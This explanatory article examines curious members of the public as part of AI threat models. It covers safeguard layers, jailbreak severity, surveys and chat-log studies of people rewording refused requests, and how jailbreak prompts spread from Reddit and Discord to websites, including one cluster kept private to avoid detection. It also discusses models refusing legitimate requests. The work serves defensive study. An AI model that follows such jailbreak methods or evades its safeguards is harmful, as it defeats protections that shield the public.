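# Curious Public Users as Part of the Threat Model for AI Deployment

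## What does it mean to include curious users in a threat model?

A threat model is a statement of who might misuse a system, what they want, what they can do, and which harms the design must prevent. The practice comes from computer security. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *threat modeling* in its glossary as a risk assessment that models attack and defence together. Engineers need a threat model because no system can resist everybody. A garden shed and a bank vault have different locks because their designers made different assumptions about who would try to break in.

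Threat models for AI chatbots and image generators usually cover people with a serious purpose, such as criminals or terrorists. A curious user, by contrast, is a member of the public who tests a system's limits with no settled plan to cause harm. Curious users may be bored, want to see what will happen, or have just had a request refused that they thought was reasonable. Most of this testing is lawful and harmless, so including curious users in a threat model does not mean treating them as suspects. Designers include them because curious users share what they find with each other, and because some will cause harm without having planned to.

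### How developers protect a public chatbot

Developers use several layers of safeguards. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes those around the company's chatbot. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a GPT-4-era overview from the research organisation GovAI, lists much the same layers for the industry as a whole.

The innermost layer is refusal training. The developer trains the model on examples of how to answer irresponsible requests until it declines them by itself. Clifford points out that a model trained this way also refuses some innocent requests.

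Classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check a model's requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. Anthropic runs several at once, each looking for one type of harm. When a classifier detects a problem, the system can stop the answer or add instructions that steer the model elsewhere. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests, which are called false positives, and sometimes miss harmful ones. The developer chooses which kind of error it prefers. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the return of its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic explained that it deliberately blocks some cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A false positive seems unreasonable to the person who typed the request, and some people respond by trying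 to get around the safeguard.

A company's usage policy sets out what customers may do, and the company can warn people who break it or close their accounts. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools*, a help page for businesses that build their own products on Claude, recommends that they consider requiring users to sign up, and that they warn, slow down or suspend customers who repeatedly break the rules.

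The last layer is monitoring, which looks across many conversations after they have happened. One technique summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together, which can expose an account whose requests look innocent one at a time. Monitoring is more useful in some areas than in others. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that it had given less weight to offline monitoring for chemical and biological weapons because the results had not been actionable enough.

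Account rules and monitoring generally need a pattern before they can do much. Somebody who makes one odd request on a Tuesday evening and never comes back will normally meet only the refusal training and the classifiers. And a layer protects only the traffic it covers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's blocking classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to Claude that way. (These were contractors and not the general public, but the point about coverage is the same.)

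### Jailbreaks, small and universal

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Microsoft (2024) argued that a jailbreak's severity should depend only on what follows from it. If a chatbot shows one user some nasty text, the incident is limited and isolated. It is more serious if the system goes on to take automated actions, or if other people can see what it produced. Microsoft's list of possible harms also includes making a system misbehave in a "newsworthy and screenshot-able way", which a curious user can do in an afternoon without any ill will.

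Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers were blocking only out of caution. A narrow harmful one unlocks only one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal one unlocks a whole class of forbidden requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* predicts that people will find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, and admits that making any model fully immune is probably impossible.

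*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked example of how a developer might argue that its safeguards suffice, defines a universal jailbreak more strictly. It must be a procedure that turns any question into a new one that draws the same answer unrestricted access would give, and it must be automatic or trivial for a human to carry out. The second requirement is important for casual users because it means they can reuse a jailbreak with hardly any skill, even though discovering it may have taken a great deal.

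### Three people and one blocked picture

In a hypothetical case, an image generator refuses to make a realistic photograph of a town's mayor being led away in handcuffs, because its rules forbid fake arrest photographs of real people. Three residents ask for the picture.

The first user wants the image for a joke in a group chat. After the refusal, she rewords her request twice, then settles for a cartoon of no specific person and stops trying. She is a curious user, and the refusal was enough to prevent harm.

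The second person is angry with the mayor about parking charges and would like the neighbourhood's online group to believe the picture. He wouldn't study how to make it, but he searches for a minute, finds a prompt that somebody else has posted, and pastes it in. He posts the picture if the prompt works and gives up if it doesn't. This is opportunistic misuse, which people attempt because it is easy and drop when it becomes hard. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) similarly observes that opportunistic cybercriminals with little experience are more likely to adopt tools that require minimal expertise.

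The third works for a rival's campaign and wants the picture to circulate before the vote. When the pasted prompt fails, he spends a week trying variations, opens a second account after the company suspends his first, and tries competing services. Finally he switches to an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, where the company's filters and account rules don't apply. This is determined misuse, in which someone with a fixed goal will spend time, money or skill to get around obstacles.

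These people differ in goal, skill and persistence, but the three do not always go together. A hobbyist may spend weeks on a jailbreak because they enjoy the puzzle, and may be more skilled than the campaign worker without sharing the campaign worker's goal. A determined person may have little skill. Persistence in pursuing a harmful goal distinguishes the determined attacker, but a safeguard based only on the text of a request offers little way to tell that attacker's first attempt from the joker's.

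People also move between groups, so the labels describe episodes better than they describe people. The woman with the joke might see the working prompt in a friend's reply, paste it out of curiosity, and like the result enough to share it more widely. The angry resident might enjoy the reaction to his picture and come back with a plan.

Most published attacker profiles describe people who are more capable or more determined than a curious user. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes six attributes for describing attackers, because earlier work is scattered across policy documents, biosecurity research and intelligence vocabularies. Even a category it cites with "opportunistic" in its name describes one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. In *An Example Safety Case for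 Safeguards Against Misuse*, a "novice" has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, which seems closer to an ordinary user, but a misuse attempt begins only once the novice has spent more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. By that definition, none of the three residents, including the campaign worker, has made a misuse attempt.

### Whom Anthropic's ASL-3 threat model names

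Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) publicly summarizes the threat model for a real product, though the details remain internal. The company wrote the report in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. The levels come from the company's rules for models with dangerous capabilities, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which it first issued in September 2023 and comprehensively rewrote in February 2026.

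The attackers in the summary are individuals or groups with "basic STEM backgrounds" who might make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic expected that non-experts would need dozens of queries over weeks or months to make progress, so it "provisionally excluded" threats that involve only short interactions from its main analysis. It acknowledged that somebody might obtain a useful plan in one sitting and carry it out without further help, but argued that a person with months to work would gain far more from repeated advice.

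*Activating ASL3 Protections*, a companion announcement from Anthropic, says the new measures are not meant to address harms unrelated to those weapons, defend against jailbreaks that are not universal, or stop people from extracting single facts that are commonly available. The company's baseline protections cover these, and include the usage policy, refusal training and channels for reporting problems. The harm, the attacker and the time spent would each put a faked arrest photograph outside the ASL-3 threat model.

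This is a sensible way to draw the line for a catastrophic weapon. Curious users are not on the list of attackers, but Anthropic's argument still relies on them. Anthropic considered seven variants of the threat and ranked first the one in which an attacker uses a highly effective universal jailbreak that is already public, meaning that anyone can find it by searching for a word like "jailbreak". Since the attacker only copies the jailbreak, the person who discovered it could be anyone, including a hobbyist with no interest in weapons.

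The gap in effort between the two can be very large. In a public challenge against an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 testers got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, and only four answered all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each by Anthropic's estimate, and 50 on average. (Even then the method was not trivial to reuse. With seven answers in hand, the eighth still took at least three hours of active work.)

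Anthropic also treated people who post jailbreaks as a source of warning. It thought an attacker was unlikely to be able to rely on a secret universal jailbreak, partly because he would have to find it well before paid bug hunters and people who publish jailbreaks. It also reasoned that people had somewhat limited incentives to look for one, since its classifiers blocked only a small number of applications, though this is a guess about the motives of a large group. By the same reasoning, the wider safety margin on Fable 5 should give more people a reason to look, although that margin concerns cybersecurity rather than weapons of mass destruction.

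Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report kept the core assumption about sustained guidance and narrowed the analysis to chemical and biological weapons. The company knew of no publicly known universal jailbreak of the upgraded classifiers since May 2025, although the ones that testers found privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped. By the company's own account, then, the threat model has held up fairly well for the harm it covers, though it was never meant to address the angry resident.

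Developers' accounts of actual misuse also tend to focus on serious cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers operations, from cyberattacks to fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and warns in the introduction that they "aren't typical misuse". Someone who learned about misuse only from such cases would know very little about users who aren't determined attackers.

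### When the adversary is a crowd

What changes in a design, then, when the adversary is a large, casual crowd and not a few experts?

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* uses two curves, one relating the time a person spends to their chance of success and the other describing how much time people are willing to spend. If N people try, a share f(t) of them spend time t, and p(t) is the chance of success within that time, then the expected number of successes is N × Σ f(t)p(t), summed over all values of t. With invented numbers, ten experts who each have an even chance of success after a month of work produce five successes, while a million people who each have a one in ten thousand chance in their first five minutes produce a hundred. A defence that adds a week to the experts' work doesn't prevent any of those hundred successes, because no one in the larger group would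 have spent a week trying.

The hundred may well matter less than the five. If the hundred are joke pictures and the five are weapons, the experts deserve nearly all of the designer's attention, which is roughly the bet behind ASL-3. But the sum also treats each attempt as independent, which is wrong for a crowd. Once one person posts a working method, everyone who reads the post has a better chance of succeeding within five minutes. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, published in mid-2026, accounts for this. Two of its four measures concern how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do. The other two concern how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into an attack, and how easily someone can obtain the technique.

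Obstacles also inconvenience users, and in a crowd most of those users are harmless. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after outside researchers reported a bypass now stops that technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more innocent requests during routine coding. A designer worried about ten experts can accept many false positives for a small gain in safety. That trade looks worse when most of the people trying to get past the safeguard are joking, and worse still if a refusal prompted some of them to try. The size of the crowd, and whether an easy opportunity creates misuse that would not otherwise happen, are empirical questions.

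There are signs of a standard aimed at the copier. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI sets a minimum for protection against serious misuse, requiring a model to include widely used defences so that it withstands popular and readily accessible jailbreaks. FAR.AI states that meeting this minimum does not make a model secure. Applied to the image generator, a similar rule should stop the man with the pasted prompt, but other defences would be needed against the campaign worker.

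## How many ordinary users try to get past refusals, and why?

The best available estimate comes from Britain, where about a quarter of people who used a chatbot at least once a week said in mid-2024 that they had tried to make it produce something it had refused to produce. They mostly did so for fun, to explore its limits, or to get a particular piece of information. However, the question they were asked covered a good deal of behaviour that few people would call an attack.

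### The UK survey

For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024 through Prolific, a company that pays members of the public to take part in research. The sample closely matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these adults, 1,166 (35.7 per cent) used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least weekly, and 1,043 of them completed the main questionnaire. Grosse and Ebert then dropped 137 people who had failed a quality check, answered implausibly fast or turned out not to use chatbots, which left 906 participants.

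Few people would describe themselves as jailbreakers, so the questions avoided the word. Grosse and Ebert asked first whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused an answer or a task. In reply, 483 people said never, 186 said once and 165 said several times. They then asked the people who had met a refusal whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot produce what it had refused. Of those, 107 had not, 114 had tried once and 117 had tried several times. (The last option on the questionnaire was actually "Yes, frequently", so somebody who had tried twice had no good answer to give.)

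In total, 231 people had tried to get past a refusal. The abstract gives this as "a fourth", which is 231 out of all 906 people. The results section gives 28 per cent, which is 231 out of the 834 people whose answers about refusals it counts, and a summary table gives 27 per cent. The paper doesn't explain what happened to the other 72 people. Dividing by 906 treats them as people who never tried, while dividing by 834 leaves them out. Either choice is defensible, and the difference is too small to affect any design decision.

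Among people who had met a refusal, roughly two in three had tried to get past one (231 of 351, calculated from Grosse and Ebert's counts). This share is more informative than the overall figure of a quarter, because about four in five of the people who had never tried had never met a refusal. The quarter may therefore reflect how often chatbots refused people in 2024 more than how willing people were to accept it. Two in three is probably a bit high, since people may remember a refusal they argued with better than one they accepted.

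If 35.7 per cent of UK adults used a chatbot weekly and a quarter of them had tried to get past refusals, then about 9 per cent of all UK adults had tried by the middle of 2024. The true number should be somewhat higher, because Grosse and Ebert did not ask people who used chatbots less often.

### What counts as trying

Grosse and Ebert define jailbreaking broadly, as trying to overcome a system's built-in limitations. Under that definition, all three residents who wanted the picture of the mayor, including the woman with the joke and the campaign worker, would have answered yes if asked whether they had tried it. So would someone who asked a harmless question again more clearly after the chatbot misread it.

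The sample certainly included people like that. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene. Another said there was nothing wrong with the request and the chatbot had misinterpreted it. Grosse and Ebert also asked how people had noticed the refusal, and 47 said the chatbot had returned an error, which may not have been a refusal.

How many of the 231 fit this description is unknown, but refusals that seem mistaken to the user are common. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) includes a small survey in which 66.3 per cent of 95 respondents said that a model had refused a request they considered legitimate. That figure is only a rough guide, because the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way even if the respondents were typical users, and they were judging their own requests. Still, it supports Grosse and Ebert's suggestion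 that "exploring a new technology" may describe most of these cases better than "jailbreaking" does.

A narrower definition would give a smaller number. The woman with the joke would have said no if asked whether she had ever used a prompt designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. The broad figure is still useful to designers because it estimates how many people will try to get past a refusal in some way, and the system has to respond to all of them. It is a poor estimate of how many will search for a jailbreak.

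The data are also more than two years old. Almost all the respondents (92.7 per cent) used ChatGPT, which had then been public for about a year and a half. Models, the requests they refuse and the people who use them have all changed. The figure could have risen or fallen since, because people who have had longer to try are more likely to have tried at least once, but newcomers may be more cautious or may meet fewer refusals. Nobody seems to have repeated the question with a national sample.

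### What people do after a refusal

Chat logs record what people typed, so they don't depend on memory as surveys do. Most research on chat logs uses two public collections. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT models from people who received free access in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where visitors could try and compare many models.

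Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used both to estimate how a refusal affects the rest of a conversation. People who make risky requests tend to have shorter conversations anyway, so comparing refused users with everyone else would be misleading. Kireyev instead compared users who made nearly identical requests to the same model, which refused some and answered others mainly because its replies are partly random, and measured whether they then sent another message.

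Kireyev had enough data for thirteen combinations of a model and a group of users. In seven of them, a refusal made users between 3 and 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. In the other six, it had no clear effect.

This figure and the two in three from the UK survey measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Grosse and Ebert asked whether a person had ever tried, while Kireyev looked at individual refusals. Someone who gives up after nine refusals and rewords the request after the tenth would still count among the 231 who had tried.

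Some of the people who appear to leave in Kireyev's analysis may have opened a new chat and tried again. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, studied 275,635 requests for stories in WildChat and traced how people revised them. When the researchers could match a request to an earlier version, the earlier version was in a different conversation 94.2 per cent of the time. Most of these revisions had nothing to do with refusals (people changed a character's name or moved the plot along), but some people may do the same after a refusal.

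Deshmukh and colleagues also counted how often people sent the same prompt twice. Among sensitive requests, 17 per cent of the prompts that followed a refusal were copies of the refused text, sent within two hours. After any other answer, the rate was 8 per cent, so people resend prompts for other reasons too, but a refusal roughly doubles the rate. For the average user, about 36 per cent of the copies sent after a refusal got through.

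Full jailbreaks followed a different pattern. When a series of story requests contained one, it first appeared in the opening version 83 per cent of the time. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that people usually jailbreak from the start and not in reaction to a refusal. They may, however, be reacting to a refusal in an earlier conversation. In the UK survey, Grosse and Ebert asked about attempts only if a person remembered a refusal, so they would have missed anyone who used a jailbreak from the start and was never refused.

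A few persistent people can account for much of the activity in a log. In one of Kireyev's groups, made up of risky conversations with GPT-3.5, users appeared slightly more likely to continue after a refusal, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. In that group, 41 per cent of the messages after a refusal were empty, which makes the model answer again. Of the messages that contained text, 78 per cent repeated or escalated the refused request. Most of the apparent increase disappeared when Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, which suggests that it came from the same individuals trying repeatedly. Deshmukh and colleagues found a similar pattern in story requests. The typical person who revised stories had one set of related requests, while the most prolific had 5,560.

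For this reason the number of attempts in a log can't be turned into a number of people. The definition of an attempt is also a problem. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, collected 2.2 million conversations and labelled about 110,000 of them, or 5 per cent, as successful or unsuccessful jailbreaks. They counted a conversation as an attempt if the user's text scored as toxic, whatever the user intended, which includes insults but leaves out polite requests for something dangerous. Some of the conversations also came from events at DEF CON, a hacking conference. The 5 per cent figure is a fair description of that collection but weak evidence about the general public.

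Kireyev warns that enthusiasts and testers are overrepresented in both public collections, and Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that some people may have chosen WildChat to make forbidden requests with less risk of being identified. The logs are therefore better evidence of the order in which people do things than of how many people do them.

### Why they do it

Grosse and Ebert let people choose more than one reason. The three most common each applied to a little over half of the 231 people: exploring the chatbot's abilities or limits (129), entertainment (121) and obtaining specific information (120). (Grosse and Ebert report that 191 people gave a single reason, but their other counts imply 126.) Grosse and Ebert added the option of exploring limits after volunteers who tested an early version of the questionnaire suggested it.

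Curiosity and fun were common motives in the survey, but the results can't establish that bad motives are rare. None of the answer options described a harmful purpose, and "to obtain desired information" could cover anything from a medicine's maximum dose to instructions for a crime. Respondents could write in their own reason, but only two did, and few people would admit to a bad motive in a paid survey.

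Men were about twice as likely as women to have tried. The 231 included 168 men and 60 women, or 32 per cent of the men in the sample and 16 per cent of the women. Information was the least common reason among the men who had tried, and entertainment was the least common among the women, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. People who felt confident with chatbots were more likely to have tried, as were both very recent and very long-standing users. Age made no significant difference.

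Grosse and Ebert then put these traits, along with others such as education and concern about privacy, into a regression, which estimates what each trait adds after allowing for the rest. None of them significantly predicted who had tried, which is odd given the large gap between men and women. Grosse and Ebert say that overlaps between some traits may have affected their analysis, since people who are confident with technology tend to be confident with chatbots too, or that the questionnaire may have left out the traits that matter. Nobody therefore has a reliable profile of who will push back against a refusal, though the result doesn't show that gender or experience is irrelevant.

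*Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) is the best source on what people enjoy about getting past refusals. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people by video in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They started with the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each of them to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. The interviews averaged nearly an hour. The researchers tagged the recordings by theme and built a general account from the tags, an approach called grounded theory.

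Most of the interviewees did it for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said one. Many were curious about what the models could do, and one man described getting "trapped for an hour or two" in something he hadn't meant to try. Another turned it into a game and challenged his friends and family to get the model to say forbidden things. Many also worried about where the technology was heading and wanted people to see how easily its controls failed. There were outside rewards too. Some interviewees did this for a living, one openly hoped that somebody would hire him to, and another had written a post that about 100,000 people saw. (How such posts spread is a separate matter.)

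Inie and colleagues mostly don't report how many people held each view, because they wanted to map the range of reasons rather than measure how common each one was. Their sample wouldn't support that measurement anyway. They sought out the most enthusiastic people they could find, so they would have missed casual users who reword a request twice and then stop. Most participants were men, partly because only four of the twelve non-male practitioners they approached agreed to an interview.

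The finding that these people meant no harm also needs care. Inie and colleagues define the activity partly by the absence of malice, and they acknowledge that interviewees would be unlikely to admit to anything illegal. The finding is quite believable for this group, because they posted their results in public and often under their own names, but designers can't use it to estimate what share of all the people who try jailbreaks are harmless.

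Fun and curiosity appear as motives in both the survey and the interviews. Half of the people in the survey also wanted information, which isn't among the main motives in the interviews. A likely reason is that people who jailbreak as a hobby mostly care whether it works, while people with a refused question want the answer. The story requests in WildChat suggest another group, who want the output for its own sake. Deshmukh and colleagues classed 43.5 per cent of those requests as explicit (sexual, fetish or body-humour content) and found that models refused about 23 per cent of the explicit requests and only 1.9 per cent of the rest. Someone who wants an erotic story isn't really motivated by curiosity and will probably be satisfied by any service that writes it.

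These reasons matter for design because they call for different responses. A clearer or partial answer may satisfy someone who wanted information, but it will not satisfy someone who enjoys trying to get past refusals, and a stronger refusal could even attract them.

### The comparison with hackers

People who break into computers give some of the same reasons. *Malicious User Experience Design Research for Cybersecurity* (Trowbridge, Sharevski and Westbrook, 2018) reviews criminologist Orly Turgeman-Goldschmidt's interviews with 54 Israeli hackers, 51 of them men. The hackers said they were motivated by fun, thrills and curiosity, but also by power, revenge, economic justice and how easy it was. Many saw their hacking as entertainment, not crime.

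The comparison is limited. Hacking of this kind usually means entering someone else's system without permission, which is generally illegal, while rewording a request to a chatbot usually isn't. The two chatbot studies also offer little evidence of revenge or economic grievance as motives, though neither was designed to look for them.

Trowbridge and colleagues also report Madarie's finding that intellectual challenge and curiosity were not related to how often people hacked, which should make designers careful with stated motives. Madarie speculated that dislike of something might drive hackers more than what they value. If chatbot users are similar, knowing that someone began out of curiosity would barely help predict whether they will continue. Nobody seems to have run the same test on these users.

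### How good they are at it

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed people trying to get past GPT-3.5's refusals. That model is now very old, so the success rates are outdated, but what people did still shows where beginners start and what experience adds.

Yu and colleagues recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth, all aged 45 or under with some experience of ChatGPT. Each person rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The 46 who gave themselves 5 or less were "novices" and the other 46 were "experts". The researchers asked everyone to get the model to write a believable fake news story. They explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted, and they received a $15 gift card at the end.

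Of the novices, 39 began by simply asking for the story, as did 11 of the experts. Every one of these requests failed. Then 21 novices made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and these failed too. The experts mostly skipped this stage. Forty-one of them imitated jailbreaks that were already in circulation, often down to the same keywords. (The paper prints this as 95.3 per cent, but 41 out of 46 is 89.)

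The experts got more detailed stories and were more likely to succeed in several different ways, while some novices got only refusals. Other novices succeeded with methods they had thought of themselves, and their ideas were more varied than the experts'. Yu and colleagues let half of each group use ChatGPT to help write the prompts, but this made no statistically significant difference.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people often succeeded regardless of expertise. That is true of the novices as a group, but the conditions favored success, since the participants were mostly young people who had agreed to spend time on the task for a gift card. The paper also reuses 766 failed attempts from the experiment, so participants failed at least eight times each on average. Someone at home who wants a joke picture will often stop well before the eighth failure. The experiment shows what ordinary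 people could do against a weak model when they kept trying, but not how many would keep trying outside the experiment.

It also suggests that much of the experts' skill was knowing which prompts already existed, so a person can count as skilled without having discovered any. Similarly, *WildChat* (2024) found that many of the jailbreaks in its collection of real conversations were exact copies of prompts circulating online.

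Jailbreak attempts in the chat logs aren't elaborate. Creo and colleagues compared conversations they had labelled as jailbreaks with ordinary ones on measures such as length, vocabulary and readability. Only three of the 36 comparisons showed even a small difference. Their label depends on toxic language, so the group includes plenty of people who were merely being rude, and the result is weaker evidence about carefully built jailbreaks. They also found that toxic replies in WildChat fell in June 2023, while users' own toxicity stayed about the same. They attribute the drop to model updates.

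An ordinary person's chance of getting past a safeguard depends heavily on what they ask for and which system they ask, so a single figure for the ability of "ordinary users" would mean very little. Inie told Dolan, for *LLM red teamers* (2025), that anyone with a computer and decent written language could hack any large language model. That was reasonable if it meant getting some forbidden sentence out of some chatbot, but it doesn't hold for every safeguard. In the public challenge against Anthropic's classifiers, very few of the testers who got past the first question got past all eight.

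### From attempts to harm

These studies offer only rough inputs for estimating how many attempts in a crowd succeed. The UK survey measured how many people try. The interviews covered time spent, but only among enthusiasts, most of whom spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on each attempt. Yu and colleagues measured success against a model that few people would choose today. Multiplying these figures together would be a mistake because they come from different people and years and rely on different definitions of an attempt.

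Even a good estimate of how many attempts succeed would not measure harm. Grosse and Ebert didn't ask whether the attempts worked or what people did with the results, and they say that an attempt to get round a refusal isn't necessarily a successful attack. The fake news stories were part of an experiment. Chat logs record only the conversation, not whether the text was later used in a novel, a prank or a fraud.

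One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed largely shared Microsoft's view that rude text matters little if only the person who provoked it can see it. He also described a website that generated illustrated children's stories. He had explained to somebody how its model could be manipulated, and they tried it, apparently without either of them wanting to upset a child. The site began to produce pictures of people with their heads cut off.

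Inie and colleagues also mention the older example of Robert Tappan Morris, who in 1988 wrote a program that spread by itself and brought down the early internet. He made it "simply to see if it could be done". Most curious users will never cause damage on that scale, because the systems they are playing with can't do much harm from inside a chat window.

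## How does one person's discovery reach many others?

Unlike Morris's program, which copied itself from one computer to the next, a jailbreak spreads only when people pass it on. But passing it on is far easier than discovering it. The finder has to think of an approach and keep testing it until the model complies, while a copier only has to find the text, paste it and add a request, as the resident who was angry about parking charges would have done.

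Copying a jailbreak takes little skill because a typical shared one is just text. The copier doesn't need to install anything or know why it works, so the number of people clever enough to defeat a safeguard on their own is a poor predictor of how many will get past it.

Creo and colleagues found that jailbreak conversations were hardly more complex than ordinary ones, and they suggest that there is a practical limit to what users come up with by themselves. But users can also copy jailbreaks that they couldn't have invented. Creo and colleagues leave open whether researchers could develop more sophisticated jailbreaks that laypeople then replicate, and for that reason they warn about what academics publish.

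### What people shared in 2023

The most detailed record of this sharing is from ChatGPT's first year. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They classed 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly relying on the labels users had given them. Three people who checked a sample of 400 prompts by hand agreed with each other almost every time.

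At least 803 accounts had shared a jailbreak, and 632 of those had shared only one. Shen and colleagues conclude that amateurs do most of the sharing. But 28 accounts kept posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The busiest posted 36 jailbreaks to three Discord servers over 250 days and moved on to newer models as they came out. These figures describe people who share jailbreaks, though, and someone who posts only one may well have copied it.

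To see which prompts were related, Shen and colleagues compared every pair of jailbreaks by how many single-character changes would turn one into the other. They linked the pairs that were similar enough, then used a standard algorithm to find groups of prompts with many links to each other. This produced 131 groups, which the paper calls "communities", although they are groups of similar texts rather than people.

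About nine in ten clusters were small. On average, a small cluster appeared in two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 largest averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people spread and vary a jailbreak once it proves effective, while others soon disappear. That is plausible, but part of the difference arises because a cluster with more prompts has more chances to turn up in another place or on a later date.

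### From Reddit and Discord to the websites

Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord. The earliest large cluster surfaced on a Reddit forum for sharing prompts on 8 January 2023, and variants of it began to appear on other Reddit forums and on Discord about a month later. Websites tended to come last, with an average lag of 23 days behind the first appearance on Reddit or Discord. A developer who was watching those two platforms would therefore have had about three weeks' warning, on average, before a jailbreak reached the sites where anyone could browse for one. (Whether the developer could have fixed it in that time is a separate matter.)

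The prompts in one cluster, which Shen and colleagues named "Anarchy", spread much more slowly, taking 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to get to Reddit. In the Discord comments, the researchers found people explicitly asking others not to post the prompts publicly, because they wanted to avoid detection. Shen and colleagues say only that the delay "may be intentional", and it is a single case. If the requests did work, they kept the prompts off Reddit for most of the cluster's life, until about two and a half weeks before its last recorded appearance anywhere.

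This kind of secrecy keeps a jailbreak from casual copiers, who would never have heard of the Discord server. But it also hides the jailbreak from the developer, so the few people who have it can keep using it for longer.

The way jailbreaks usually spread changed in the autumn of 2023. Until August, most of each month's jailbreaks came from Reddit and Discord. From September, more than three-quarters came from websites, where several new clusters also began. Shen and colleagues explain that users had started to package a jailbreak with a model and offer the two as a service on sites such as FlowGPT, using Reddit and Discord to advertise them. A visitor to such a service doesn't have to paste anything and may not know that a jailbreak is involved.

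Some of this shift may reflect a change in what people shared as well as where they shared it. Another team later reviewed 2,674 entries from the dataset Shen and colleagues released (which has more entries than the paper counts) and set aside 1,036 from FlowGPT. These were mostly long role-play stories written to elicit explicit content, and nobody could have reused them for a different request. The rise of the websites in late 2023 was therefore partly a rise in shared erotica, which fits the large number of explicit story requests in WildChat.

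### A model of copiers

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) rechecked the data. They studied how well a jailbreak detector, a type of classifier, keeps up as people move from one jailbreak to the next. Real traffic from a chatbot company would have been the best test, but privacy restrictions ruled it out, so they built a substitute that covers February to December 2023.

Most of the jailbreaks in it came from JailbreakChat, a website Alex Albert started. According to Fortune (2023), visitors could add their own jailbreaks, try other people's, and vote them up or down based on how well they worked. The site displayed the most popular first. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of the site's data and used the votes to estimate which jailbreaks people might have used each day.

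The model has two kinds of user. Novices want something that works and are likely to come across whatever is popular, so they pick a jailbreak with probability proportional to its net votes, v (upvotes minus downvotes). Experienced users follow trends, so they pick in proportion to how fast the votes are rising, dv/dt. Neither kind picks jailbreaks with negative values. Each simulated choice is equally likely to come from either kind.

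Suppose an old jailbreak has 900 votes and has stopped gaining any, while a new one has 100 votes and gains 30 a day. A novice picks the old one 90 per cent of the time, while an experienced user always picks the new one. If there are as many novices as experienced users, the new jailbreak gets 55 per cent of the choices although it has only a tenth of the votes.

Piet and colleagues assumed this behaviour. They did not observe any novices or experienced users, and they did not measure the even split between them. The assumption is a reasonable guess about how people choose from a ranked list, but it is not evidence that beginners copy old jailbreaks and experts copy new ones.

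Piet and colleagues drew ten jailbreaks a day from this model, 3,000 in all, and added about 900 that they had confirmed by hand in Shen and colleagues' data. They paired each jailbreak with a harmful request and mixed these with 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat. For a detector trained on the first month alone, the share of jailbreaks missed rose from 0.2 per cent to 5.5 per cent over nine months.

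Retraining the detector each week on its own labels for the new prompts solved most of the problem. Over the whole period, the retrained detector caught 99.7 per cent of jailbreaks, while one that was never retrained caught 95.8 per cent. Both wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in a thousand. Paying people to label every prompt would not have changed the result.

Self-labelling works only if jailbreaks change slowly, so the results depend heavily on how the test was designed. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks came from just 76 different texts, so the detector repeatedly received wording it had already processed. Shen and colleagues also report that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. If so, much of the later change in the simulated traffic came from shifting votes on existing jailbreaks, with little from new discoveries.

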